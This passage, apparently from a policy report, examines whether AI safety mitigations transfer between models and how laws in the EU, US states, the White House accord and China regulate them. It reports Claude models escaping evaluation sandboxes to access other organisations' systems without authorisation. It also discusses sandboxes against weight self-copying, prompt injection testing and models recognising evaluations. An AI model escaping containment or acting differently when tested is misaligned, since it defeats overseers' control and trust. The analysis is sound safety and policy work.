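The defence tests counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. Rule-based judges like this can be very inaccurate. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), one matched expert labels only 56% of the time, compared with 88% for a language model trained for the job.

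Niloy and Rahaman's judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes because its list of phrases had only straight ones. In their main run, with 250 prompts for each of seven models, at least 80 of the 472 recorded successes were refusals of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 49 of them, almost half of its 102 recorded successes, and a smaller Llama model wrote the other 31.

If the same share of counted successes in the defence test were actually refusals, Llama's nine successes without paraphrasing would fall to about five. Errors with paraphrasing could not offset this, because only one response there counted as a success. Llama's improvement would be 20 points and the gap between the models would be 30 points, or 1.6 standard errors, which could well be chance. Niloy and Rahaman don't report how many of the nine were refusals.

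Niloy and Rahaman also scored the main run with a language model, Phi-4. The attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40.8% to 18.4%, while the rate against Mistral rose from 39.6% to 62.0%. A large gap between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 disappeared. They had chosen Llama 3.1 for the defence tests as a highly vulnerable model, but by Phi-4's scores only one of the seven models was less vulnerable. The similar baselines in the defence test, 45% and 50%, are also doubtful, because Phi-4's scores on the full set of disguised and role-play prompts average 33% for Llama and 67% for Mistral.

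Phi-4's harm ratings may also be wrong. The model received only the first 500 characters of each response, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm.

Even with better scoring, the comparison would be unreliable because each model paraphrased its own prompts, so Llama and Mistral answered different texts. Llama may simply be better at removing the disguise. Testing whether one filter works differently on two models would require using the same paraphraser for both.

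### Judges that are more accurate on some models

The effect of a judge's errors can be worked out exactly. Let θ be the true failure rate, q₁ the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and q₀ the share of acceptable responses that it labels acceptable. The measured rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. With this judge, a true fall from 40% to 10% would appear as a fall from 54% to 36%. If the judge is equally accurate with and without the mitigation, then

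measured effect = J × true effect, where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1.

Here J is 0.6, so a 30-point improvement is measured as 18 points. Constant error rates like these shrink the measured effect but can't reverse it unless the judge is worse than guessing.

J can differ between models, which can distort comparisons. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for judges that marked exam answers. On mathematics, one judge had a J of 0.67 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.64 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. On biology, the same judge had a J of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma. If a safety judge were as uneven as this one was on biology, a mitigation that truly lowered failures by 30 points on both models would appear to lower them by 16 on Qwen and 5 on Gemma.

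Human labels on a sample of responses give estimates of q₁ and q₀, and the true rate is then (p + q₀ − 1)/J. The labels have to come from every model in the comparison. In one of Fiedler's two subjects, reusing one model's estimates for the others produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The labels should also cover responses with and without the mitigation, since an instruction or steering vector can change how a model words its answers.

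Adding more judges is a weaker remedy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several types of harmful request on which its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The three judges in PRISM disagreed about how many tool calls were harmful but agreed on the proportion of those calls that steering removed. Their agreement is reassuring only if they didn't share errors.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checked its main judge more carefully, comparing it with two human raters on 97 responses, and found 95% agreement. All five errors were safe responses that the judge had called harmful. At one steering site in the model Zamba2, attacks succeeded in 2 of 14 responses (14.3%) with the direction under test and 1 of 15 (6.7%) with a random direction, according to the human labels. The paper treats this result as undecided.

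### Splitting the variation

With results from enough models, one can estimate how much of the variation is chance. The usual tool is the random-effects model, which medical researchers use to combine trials. It treats each measured effect as a sum of three parts:

measured e(m) = μ + u_m + ε_m.

Here μ is the average true effect across models, u_m is how far model *m*'s true effect lies from that average, and ε_m is chance error. Call the variance of the true effects τ² and the squared standard error of each measurement s_m². Because the true differences and the chance errors are unrelated, their variances add up, so

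τ² ≈ variance of the measured effects − average of s_m².

A negative answer counts as zero, and standard software gives more weight to more precise results. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011) explain in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* that if every study were infinitely large, chance error would vanish and the remaining variation would be real.

Chance explains almost none of the variation in the effects of the malicious-code reminder that Liu and colleagues gave to ten agents. The effects ranged from −0.2 to 92.3 points, with a variance of 1,123. Each model faced 371 cases, so the standard errors are 1 to 3 points and their squares average about 6. Subtracting that sampling variance leaves a variance in the true effects (τ²) of roughly 1,116, or a standard deviation (τ) of 33 points.

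Researchers often report the real share of the variation instead:

I² = τ²/(τ² + s²),

where s² is a typical squared standard error. It is 99% for the reminder. A high I² doesn't mean that models differ by much, however. If τ were only 2 points, I² would be about 38% with 371 cases per model and 94% with 10,000. A regulator would learn more from τ, which is in percentage points.

The average, μ, is also easy to misread. Riley and colleagues checked 44 Cochrane reviews that used this model, and none correctly described the result as an average effect instead of one that all the studies shared.

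Two models are far too few for this method. The formula gives a τ of 32 points for the paraphrasing results, almost the same as for the reminder. But a standard method that allows for the uncertainty in τ puts the average effect of paraphrasing at 15 points, plus or minus 318, even though the effect can only lie between −100 and 100.

Even a well-estimated τ includes all variation that chance doesn't explain. If a judge is consistently less accurate on one model's outputs, or researchers tuned the method badly for that model, the difference this causes counts as real spread.

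Some differences that researchers attribute to a model may instead come from the software around it. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the random-effects model to 126 coding agents to study which habits are associated with success. Each agent paired a language model with a framework, the software that supplies its tools and workflow. A lower error rate was associated with success in 47 agents and with failure in 48. For the link between an agent's number of steps and its success, the framework accounted for 64% of the variation between agents and the model family for 10%. The study did not test safety mitigations.

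Ma and colleagues also shuffled the 43 framework labels at random. The shuffled labels still "explained" 33% of the variation on average, because there were so many of them. The problem is worse when a study includes only one model per family, because the family label then fits every difference between models perfectly, whatever the cause.

### Ceilings and floors

A mitigation can work equally well on two models in one sense and unequally in another. Deeks and colleagues give the example of a treatment that cuts everyone's risk of stroke by a fifth. It lowers a 50% risk by 10 points and a 20% risk by only 4. The natural correction is to divide the effect by the headroom:

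share of failures removed = e(m)/p₀.

In medical trials, relative measures like this tend to be more consistent between studies than differences in percentage points.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows how a model can seem to get worse at a task when the best possible score falls. Garg tested how well a small model's activations predicted a quantity that the model had to infer from its input. When the type of data changed, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score that the input allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Before the change, the model covered 78% of the range between what the simplest inputs could predict and the best possible score, and afterwards it covered 82%.

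The faithfulness instruction that Zahraei and colleagues tested raised faithfulness on disagreeable documents by 17.2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and 8.5 in Gemma 3 27B. This difference disappears when the gains are measured as a share of each model's original unfaithful summaries, because the instruction removed 57% of them in both models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 8.8 points, almost the same as Gemma, but the instruction removed only 26% of its unfaithful summaries.

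Dividing by headroom can also distort comparisons, because small changes look large in models that rarely fail. If a model fails on 6 of 300 requests, two fewer failures count as a one-third improvement. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) found a related bias in the test scores of 4,551 science students. Dividing each gain by the room left for improvement favoured groups that started with high scores. The same calculation could make a mitigation look better on models that were already fairly safe. It also exaggerates harm on those models, because a rise in failures from 2% to 6% counts as an improvement of −200%.

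A judge's false alarms create a minimum measured failure rate that scaling doesn't remove. With the q₀ = 0.7 judge, a model that never fails would have a measured failure rate of 30%. If a model's true failure rate were 40%, a perfect mitigation would then appear to remove only 44% of the failures.

Chance also makes mitigations appear to work better on models with higher baseline failure rates. A model that fails unusually often by luck in the first test will probably do better in the second, with or without a mitigation. Researchers who pick models for their high measured failure rates, as Niloy and Rahaman did, need to measure the baseline again after picking them to avoid this.

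### Tuning and publication

Unequal tuning can produce large false differences between models. The function vectors that Da Silva and colleagues tested worked in far more cases after a full search for settings than with the defaults. Anyone who had run the search for some models and used the defaults on the rest would have found a big difference between the two groups. Some cases failed even after the search, though, so tuning isn't the whole explanation.

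Even honest tuning makes a mitigation look better on the model it was tuned on. Suppose a developer tries ten instructions on 100 requests each, and the model's true failure rate is 30% with every one of them. The best instruction will appear to fail about 23% of the time, by luck. On a second model with the same true rate, it will fail about 30% of the time, and the developer may conclude that it transferred badly. Retesting the chosen instruction on the first model with new requests would reveal the mistake.

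Selective publication could bias the evidence in either direction. Deeks and colleagues warn that studies often go missing because their findings were unwelcome or uninteresting. Researchers proposing a defence have a reason to report the models on which it works, while those writing about failures have a reason to report the reversals. Nobody knows how many results of either kind remain unpublished. Studies that report every model on a long list are less prone to this bias than papers about one striking pair of models.

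Reversals deserve particular suspicion because, according to Deeks and colleagues, medical treatments rarely help one group and harm another. Three of the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested became noticeably less faithful with the instruction. The loss of 2.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B is about 1.5 standard errors and may be chance. The loss of 5.2 points on Tulu 3 8B is more than 2 standard errors, and the loss of 6.6 points on Gemma 3 12B is almost 4, so at least the Gemma loss is probably real.

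### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of transfer would have:

- the same few hundred requests for every model, with and without the mitigation, plus harmless requests to measure over-refusal
- the same number of tuning attempts for each model, with the final test on separate data
- a control, such as an irrelevant instruction of similar length or the random vectors that Syed used
- at least two judges from different developers
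- human labels for a sample of each model's responses, both with and without the mitigation
- more than ten models, with several from each family. Deeks and colleagues advise against looking for the causes of variation in fewer than ten studies.

None of the studies of instructions, steering or training clearly meets all of these conditions, but some rule out several of the rival explanations.

| Finding | Models | What it largely rules out | Main weakness |
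|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about malicious code (Liu and colleagues) | 10 | Chance, headroom | No clean repositories |
| Faithfulness instruction (Zahraei and colleagues) | 15 | Chance, headroom | Humans checked only 100 summaries |
| Borrowed refusal examples (Helm and colleagues) | 23 | Dependence on one judge | Much more over-refusal |
| Function vectors (Da Silva and colleagues) | Up to 36 | Judge error, unequal tuning | Simple tasks, not safety |
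| Steering against hallucination (Siu and colleagues) | 3 | Copied settings | Too few models |
| Steering of tool calls (Bonás and colleagues) | 2 | Random disturbance, dependence on one judge | Too few models |
| Inoculation against harassment (Africa and Holmes) | 3 | Different training data | One model per family |
| Paraphrasing (Niloy and Rahaman) | 2 | Little | Sample, judge and paraphraser |

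The evidence that models really differ is strongest for instructions. The ten agents started with similar failure rates, so headroom can't explain the spread in the malicious-code results. Judge error could explain it only if the scoring were accurate on Gemini 3 Pro but missed almost any improvement on Kimi K2. As a partial control, Zahraei and colleagues also tested a generic system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant. This prompt changed the faithfulness gap by 5 points or less on almost every model, which suggests that the instruction's larger effects came from its content.

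There is good evidence that the same steering procedure works on some models and fails on others in simple tasks with easily checked answers. Studies of safety behaviours suggest the same, but each tested only a handful of models.

The evidence on differences between models is weakest for safety training, largely because each extra model needs its own training runs. Inoculation raised OLMo's harassment score, and a lack of room for improvement can't explain that increase. Repeating the training on a second OLMo model, and on the first with a different random seed, would help show whether the increase came from the model family, the particular model or one unlucky run.

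## What current laws and standards require of developers

Most European and American rules for the most advanced models are process rules, which require a developer to assess risks, plan for them, document the plan and follow it. None requires a particular safety instruction, steering vector or training recipe. The European code of practice adds an outcome rule, which requires developers to reach a stated result by whatever means but lets them define most of that result. Technique rules, which require a specific method, are easier to find in computer security and in rules for consumer chatbots.

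A single law can mix all three kinds of rule, so it helps to sort them clause by clause, according to what a developer would have to show an inspector: the installed measure, a result, or a plan and the records of having followed it.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, which has applied since August 2, 2025, requires these providers to assess and mitigate the risk but gives little detail on how to comply.

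A voluntary code of practice details how providers can comply. Independent experts prepared the code, which came out on July 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, and providers that don't sign must do so by other means. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Alibaba, which make Llama and Qwen, are not on the list, but Article 55 still applies to any of their models that pose systemic risk in the EU.

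Commitment 4 in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is the closest thing to an outcome rule for advanced models. A developer may proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable". Otherwise the developer must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess the risks again.

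The developer makes this determination itself, using criteria it has written and justified. For each risk, it normally defines tiers based on what the model can do, such as how much help it could give someone building a weapon. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The chapter sets no maximum attack success rate, so two developers could adopt different limits and both comply. Developers must also leave a safety margin that allows for the possibility that users will bypass or disable a mitigation.

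Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which Measure 5.1 requires to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The measure's examples include filtering the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. A developer can leave out any of these. Steering and safety instructions aren't named, but both would fit the list's broad category of changing the model's behaviour in the interests of safety.

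In recital (f), part of the chapter's preamble, the signatories acknowledge that nobody has settled which methods work best. They agree that if a developer can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are also more efficient, those means should count as advances in the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. This helps a developer whose model doesn't respond to the usual defence. However, a recital only guides how people interpret the commitments, and the developer still has to demonstrate those outcomes.

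Recital (a) is somewhat at odds with this, because it recognises that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A regulator could therefore point to a newly published defence and ask why a developer hasn't adopted it. The developer's best answer would be a test showing that the defence does little on its own model.

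### What the code requires developers to test

Appendix 3.3 of the chapter requires developers to assess "the extent to which their mitigations work as planned", including under attack. They must test a mitigation more thoroughly the more their decision to release a model depends on it. They must also consider how likely the mitigation is to become more or less effective in future.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these providers. The report must compare the model's risks with mitigations in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. This is close to measuring e(m), though the developer can express a risk as a score or a category instead of a failure rate. The report must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and include at least five random samples of inputs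 and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Independent evaluators can check some of this. The developer must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable released version of its model and to the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. With both versions, an evaluator could measure e(m) directly. The developer is exempt from this duty for a model it shows to be "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

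Many of the chapter's evaluation standards would make comparisons between models more reliable. Its examples of good practice include large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, controls for confounding variables and repeated runs under different conditions. The chapter is weaker on over-refusal. Recital (f) favours methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for biomedical work, but Appendix 3.3 doesn't require developers to count how many harmless requests a mitigation blocks. A mitigation that blocked many of them could therefore do well in a test limited to what the appendix lists.

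### Published plans in three American states

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, enacted on September 29, 2025. The law covers "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers of these models that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

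The main duty is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework describes how the developer approaches ten subjects. Three concern mitigations directly: applying them in response to risk assessments, reviewing whether they are adequate before deciding to deploy a model, and using third parties to assess their effectiveness. The section doesn't specify a mitigation or a level of performance.

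A developer can nevertheless bind itself to a particular technique by promising it in its own framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and violations include failing to comply with one's own framework. If a company's framework promises a certain filter on every frontier model, the company has to install it even on a model where it does nothing. The company can change the framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A safer promise would be to test whatever mitigation the company uses on each new model and replace it if the results are poor.

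The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A company that presented an old model's results as evidence about a new one might break this rule, although the section exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments for that model and their results, so readers can at least see whether the company claims to have tested the new model.

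These duties apply only to catastrophic risks. California defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Harassment by a chatbot or a summary that reverses a study's findings on vaccines would not normally qualify. Most of the experiments on transfer measured milder harms like these, so they are only indirect evidence about the mitigations that matter most under these laws.

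New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. According to the law firm Davis Polk, its central duty is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

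The Illinois law, SB 315, repeats California's list of ten subjects almost word for word but also requires audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither of the other states requires audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
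| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

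The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and describe any material departures. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The Act doesn't require the auditor to run the model or measure a mitigation's effects.

The audit's quality therefore depends heavily on the framework. Suppose a developer's filter worked on last year's model but does nothing on this year's. If the framework calls for a fresh test of every mitigation on every model, the auditor should notice a missing test or a bad result. If it only calls for senior staff to review whether mitigations are adequate, the auditor could find that the staff held the review as promised, even if they relied on last year's numbers. A demanding auditor might criticise such a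 review as a weak internal control, but the Act doesn't require that conclusion.

### The White House accord

The federal government has no equivalent law. It has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for advanced models:

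- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls operate as intended
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. It gave no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting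 to review compliance. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord's auditors have a more useful task than those in Illinois. They are supposed to assess whether the controls work, and doing that properly requires testing the controls on the company's current models. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement, so a company that ignores its auditor faces no penalty.

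The accord also includes a requirement about outcomes, that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. It doesn't specify how to test for this. If the requirement is taken literally, a single failure would breach it, however good the company's controls were.

A separate order, Executive Order 14409, could let the government run its own tests. President Trump issued it in June 2026, and it directs a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

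### Rules that do name techniques

The European code is much more specific about protecting a model's weights from theft than about making the model behave safely. Its Appendix 4 lists techniques such as multi-factor authentication for staff, encryption of stored weights with at least 256-bit security, and limits on how fast data can leave an interface. These techniques are defaults, and Measure 6.2 lets a developer use "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives" instead if it explains the choice in its report.

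Naming techniques is less risky for this purpose because most of them don't act through the model. Encryption protects a file of weights equally well whether the file contains Llama or Qwen. The exception on the list is sandboxing. Developers are to run models in isolated environments with restricted access to the outside, to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights to another computer. Whether a sandbox holds depends partly on how good the model is at finding a way out, so a sandbox that contained one model may not contain its successor. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

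California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, was signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots designed for social relationships. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator can do this with a timer in the app, which works the same way whichever model writes the replies. If the operator relied on a system prompt instruction instead, it would need to check that the model gave the reminder on time.

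China has gone further in specifying safety measures for chatbots. TC260-003, a technical document its national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, called for a library of at least 10,000 keywords for screening content. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. The library's size is easy to inspect but is a poor measure of its effect, which also depends on what the model behind the filter already refuses.

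The same Chinese document also required a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. This outcome rule applies to the finished service, so it doesn't matter whether a mitigation worked on some other model. It also limits over-refusal, which the American state laws don't cover. The invented model E, with its 35% over-refusal, would exceed the 5% limit.

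### How a technique could enter a process rule

Standards could make the process rules more specific without any change in the law. California and Illinois both require a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The best-known American standard for AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework, is also mostly about process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023. This voluntary standard organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A companion document from 2024 suggests specific, voluntary actions for generative AI.

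The White House accord may produce something more concrete, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they settled on a common list of safety instructions or filters, other developers would have a reason to include it in their frameworks, and California can fine a developer for not following its own framework. A technique that six companies chose for their own models could then become binding on another developer, whose model might respond to it differently.

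In Europe, a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could have a similar effect. The AI Act lets providers rely on the code of practice until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. A provider that follows the standard is then legally presumed to comply. Providers could still choose another method, but they would have to prove that it was good enough. If the standard named techniques, recital (f) of the code would no longer be much help.

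### When a mitigation stops working on the next model

The rules differ in what they would require if a mitigation worked on a developer's current model but did nothing on the next one.

| Requirement | What it binds | If the mitigation fails on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Commitments 4 and 5 | An outcome that the developer defines | If the risk is then unacceptable, the developer has to add something else or hold the model back |
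| Frameworks in California, New York and Illinois | A process | It depends on what the developer's framework promises |
| White House accord | A process, voluntarily | The external auditor should notice, but nobody can enforce a remedy |
| EU security list, Californian reminders | Techniques | Little changes, because most of these measures act outside the model |
| Chinese keyword library | A technique | The provider has to keep the library anyway |
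| Chinese refusal tests | An outcome | The service fails unless other measures make up the difference |

The only requirements that depend on a specific measure continuing to work as models change are the keyword library, the sandbox and any technique a developer has written into its own framework. The sandbox matters most because the harm from a failure could be severe. However, the European code lets a developer substitute something better and requires the developer to show that the objective is met.

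The process rules don't require any particular mitigation, so they would remain workable even if none transferred between model families. But a developer can also comply while relying on a mitigation that has stopped working. The European code guards against this best because it requires tests of the mitigations on which a release depends. Under the state laws, protection depends on the testing that each developer has promised to do.

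## Should rules name techniques or test outcomes?

To close the gap that process rules leave, legislators could require developers to use specific mitigations or require their models to achieve specific results. Regulators of food, pollution and finance have long faced the same choice.

### When each kind of rule should work

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) uses the usual academic names for the three kinds of rule, drawing on work by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and others. Technique rules are a form of prescriptive regulation, which can also dictate behaviour or procedures. Outcome rules are performance-based regulation, and process rules are management-based regulation.

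In a 2003 article, Coglianese and David Lazer argued that the choice depends mainly on how well the regulator can measure results and how similar the regulated firms are. Outcome rules suit results that are easy to measure, and technique rules suit firms similar enough for the same technique to work at all of them. If results are hard to measure and the firms differ, process rules are the remaining option.

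Requiring safety instructions looks like a poor idea because models respond to them so differently. Measures that act outside the model, such as encrypting its weights, are better suited to rules that name a technique. Whether rules that name test outcomes are practical depends on how far regulators can trust the tests.

Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, reach a different answer by basing the choice on how well engineers understand the technology. They recommend technique rules where engineers still work by trial and error, process rules where engineers have reliable methods but can't fully explain them, and outcome rules for mature technologies. They put the large models behind AI products in the trial-and-error group. They warn that outcome rules for such a technology could end in disaster, because without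 agreed standards of measurement an outcome rule may amount to no rule.

The warning about measurement is sound, but it doesn't support naming techniques. A regulator who names a technique has to know that it works, which is hardest while engineers are still working by trial and error. Wu and Liu's main example is the catalytic converter, which they say the US government mandated to cut car exhaust emissions by 90%. But the Clean Air Act of 1970 set the 90% cut and left carmakers to work out how to achieve it, so the case is better evidence for outcome rules. A converter also cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, which makes it more like an output filter than a safety instruction.

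### The case for naming a technique

When a rule names a technique, an inspector can quickly check whether a company has installed it. The company also knows in advance what it has to do, and a small company can follow published instructions without building a test laboratory. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, agree that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce.

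A stronger argument is that some harms are too rare or too severe to measure. If a model never fails in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes an unusually large test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had Astra label research data 20,000 times with a prompt explaining the harm that false labels would do. Astra falsified none, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700, or 150 falsifications a day in a service that handled a million such tasks daily. Even a much lower rate could be unacceptable for help with a biological weapon, and nobody can stage a real attack as a test.

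In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) accept technology-specific rules as a last resort, on three conditions. Technology-neutral rules must be demonstrably impractical. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. And the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. They compare catastrophic AI risks to those of nuclear power, where waiting to punish a company after an accident would be too late.

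A rule requiring a safety instruction for coding agents would probably fail the first condition, because a regulator can measure how often an agent runs malicious code. A rule requiring a filter against help with biological weapons is more likely to meet the first two. The third condition depends on how well the measure works on each model the rule covers, so even here a regulator has to consider whether the filter transfers between models.

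### Complying without any benefit

OpenAI's tests of workplace agents show what can go wrong. The agents used email, browsers and sales software in simulated offices, where a careless agent could leak data or make an unauthorised payment. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a safety instruction that lists the actions an agent must not take without first getting the user's approval. Luna, Terra and Sol are three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generation.

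| Model | Harmful outcomes without policy | With policy | e(m), in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 12.5 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.8 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 12% |

The policy removed roughly the same share of failures on all three GPT-5.6 models, which is good evidence that it transfers between models of the same generation from one developer. It did little for Astra, which had little room to improve.

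Suppose a law required every workplace agent to carry this policy. It would allow Sol with the policy, even though 8% of its runs ended in harm, and forbid Astra without the policy, which was safer at 3.4%.

OpenAI's policy did no overall harm, but the instruction to summarise faithfully made Gemma 3 12B less faithful, and inoculation more than doubled OLMo's harassment score. If a rule required a technique that had such an effect, a developer who discovered it would have to choose between obeying the law and selling the safer model. An inspector who checked only for the required technique would pass the less safe version.

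Technique rules also encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule while avoiding its purpose. Wang and colleagues call this "perverse innovation", a term from the legal scholar Dan Burk. Their example is the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. Companies could similarly meet a requirement to include a safety instruction at almost no cost by using vague wording, like the instruction that had almost no effect on Grok in the *SafeRedirect* experiments.

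### Testing the result instead

An outcome rule accounts for the fact that a mitigation can work on one model and not another. If a model doesn't respond to the usual instruction, its developer has to find something that works, while the developer of a model that is already safe enough needn't add anything. Developers can also adopt better methods without waiting for the law to change.

All this depends on a good test. Wang and colleagues argue that tests worked well for older AI systems because each had one task. For example, a tool that predicts loan defaults has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and results that another tester can reproduce. A general-purpose model has none of these advantages, and its behaviour changes with the prompts and fine-tuning that other companies add. Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should usually focus on uses and consequences.

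This is a good argument against setting a single pass mark for a model across every use. It is weaker against testing a finished product for a particular failure, such as a coding agent installing malicious code. That test has a clear target, and it covers the model together with any instructions and filters the company has added.

The choice of judge can still determine which models pass, as in Bonás and colleagues' counts of harmful tool calls. The rule would have to specify the judge, and the regulator would have to check the judge's verdicts against human labels for each model family.

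Tests also go out of date. OpenAI retired two of its tests for prompt injection, in which text from a web page or document hijacks an agent, because recent models scored close to the maximum on them. If a law required such a test, every new model would pass and the regulator would learn nothing from the results.

A fixed set of attacks can also favour some models over others. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts designed to break its earlier GPT models, then tested both old and new models on them. The older models scored poorly, which the company says is to be expected because the attacks targeted them. If a regulator adopted a similar set for the whole industry, a model from another family might score well only because the attacks weren't designed for it.

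Developers can also train on the test, deliberately or not. OpenAI took half of its attack prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, and wrote several of its other tests after Astra's training had finished. A regulator could get similar protection by keeping its questions secret and replacing them often.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to guard against. Testers usually measure it by looking for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes before acting. In Apollo's tests, Astra showed such signs in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest setting. The older GPT-5.5 showed them in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Apollo concluded, partly because it had only three days for testing, that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about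 whether Astra was aligned.

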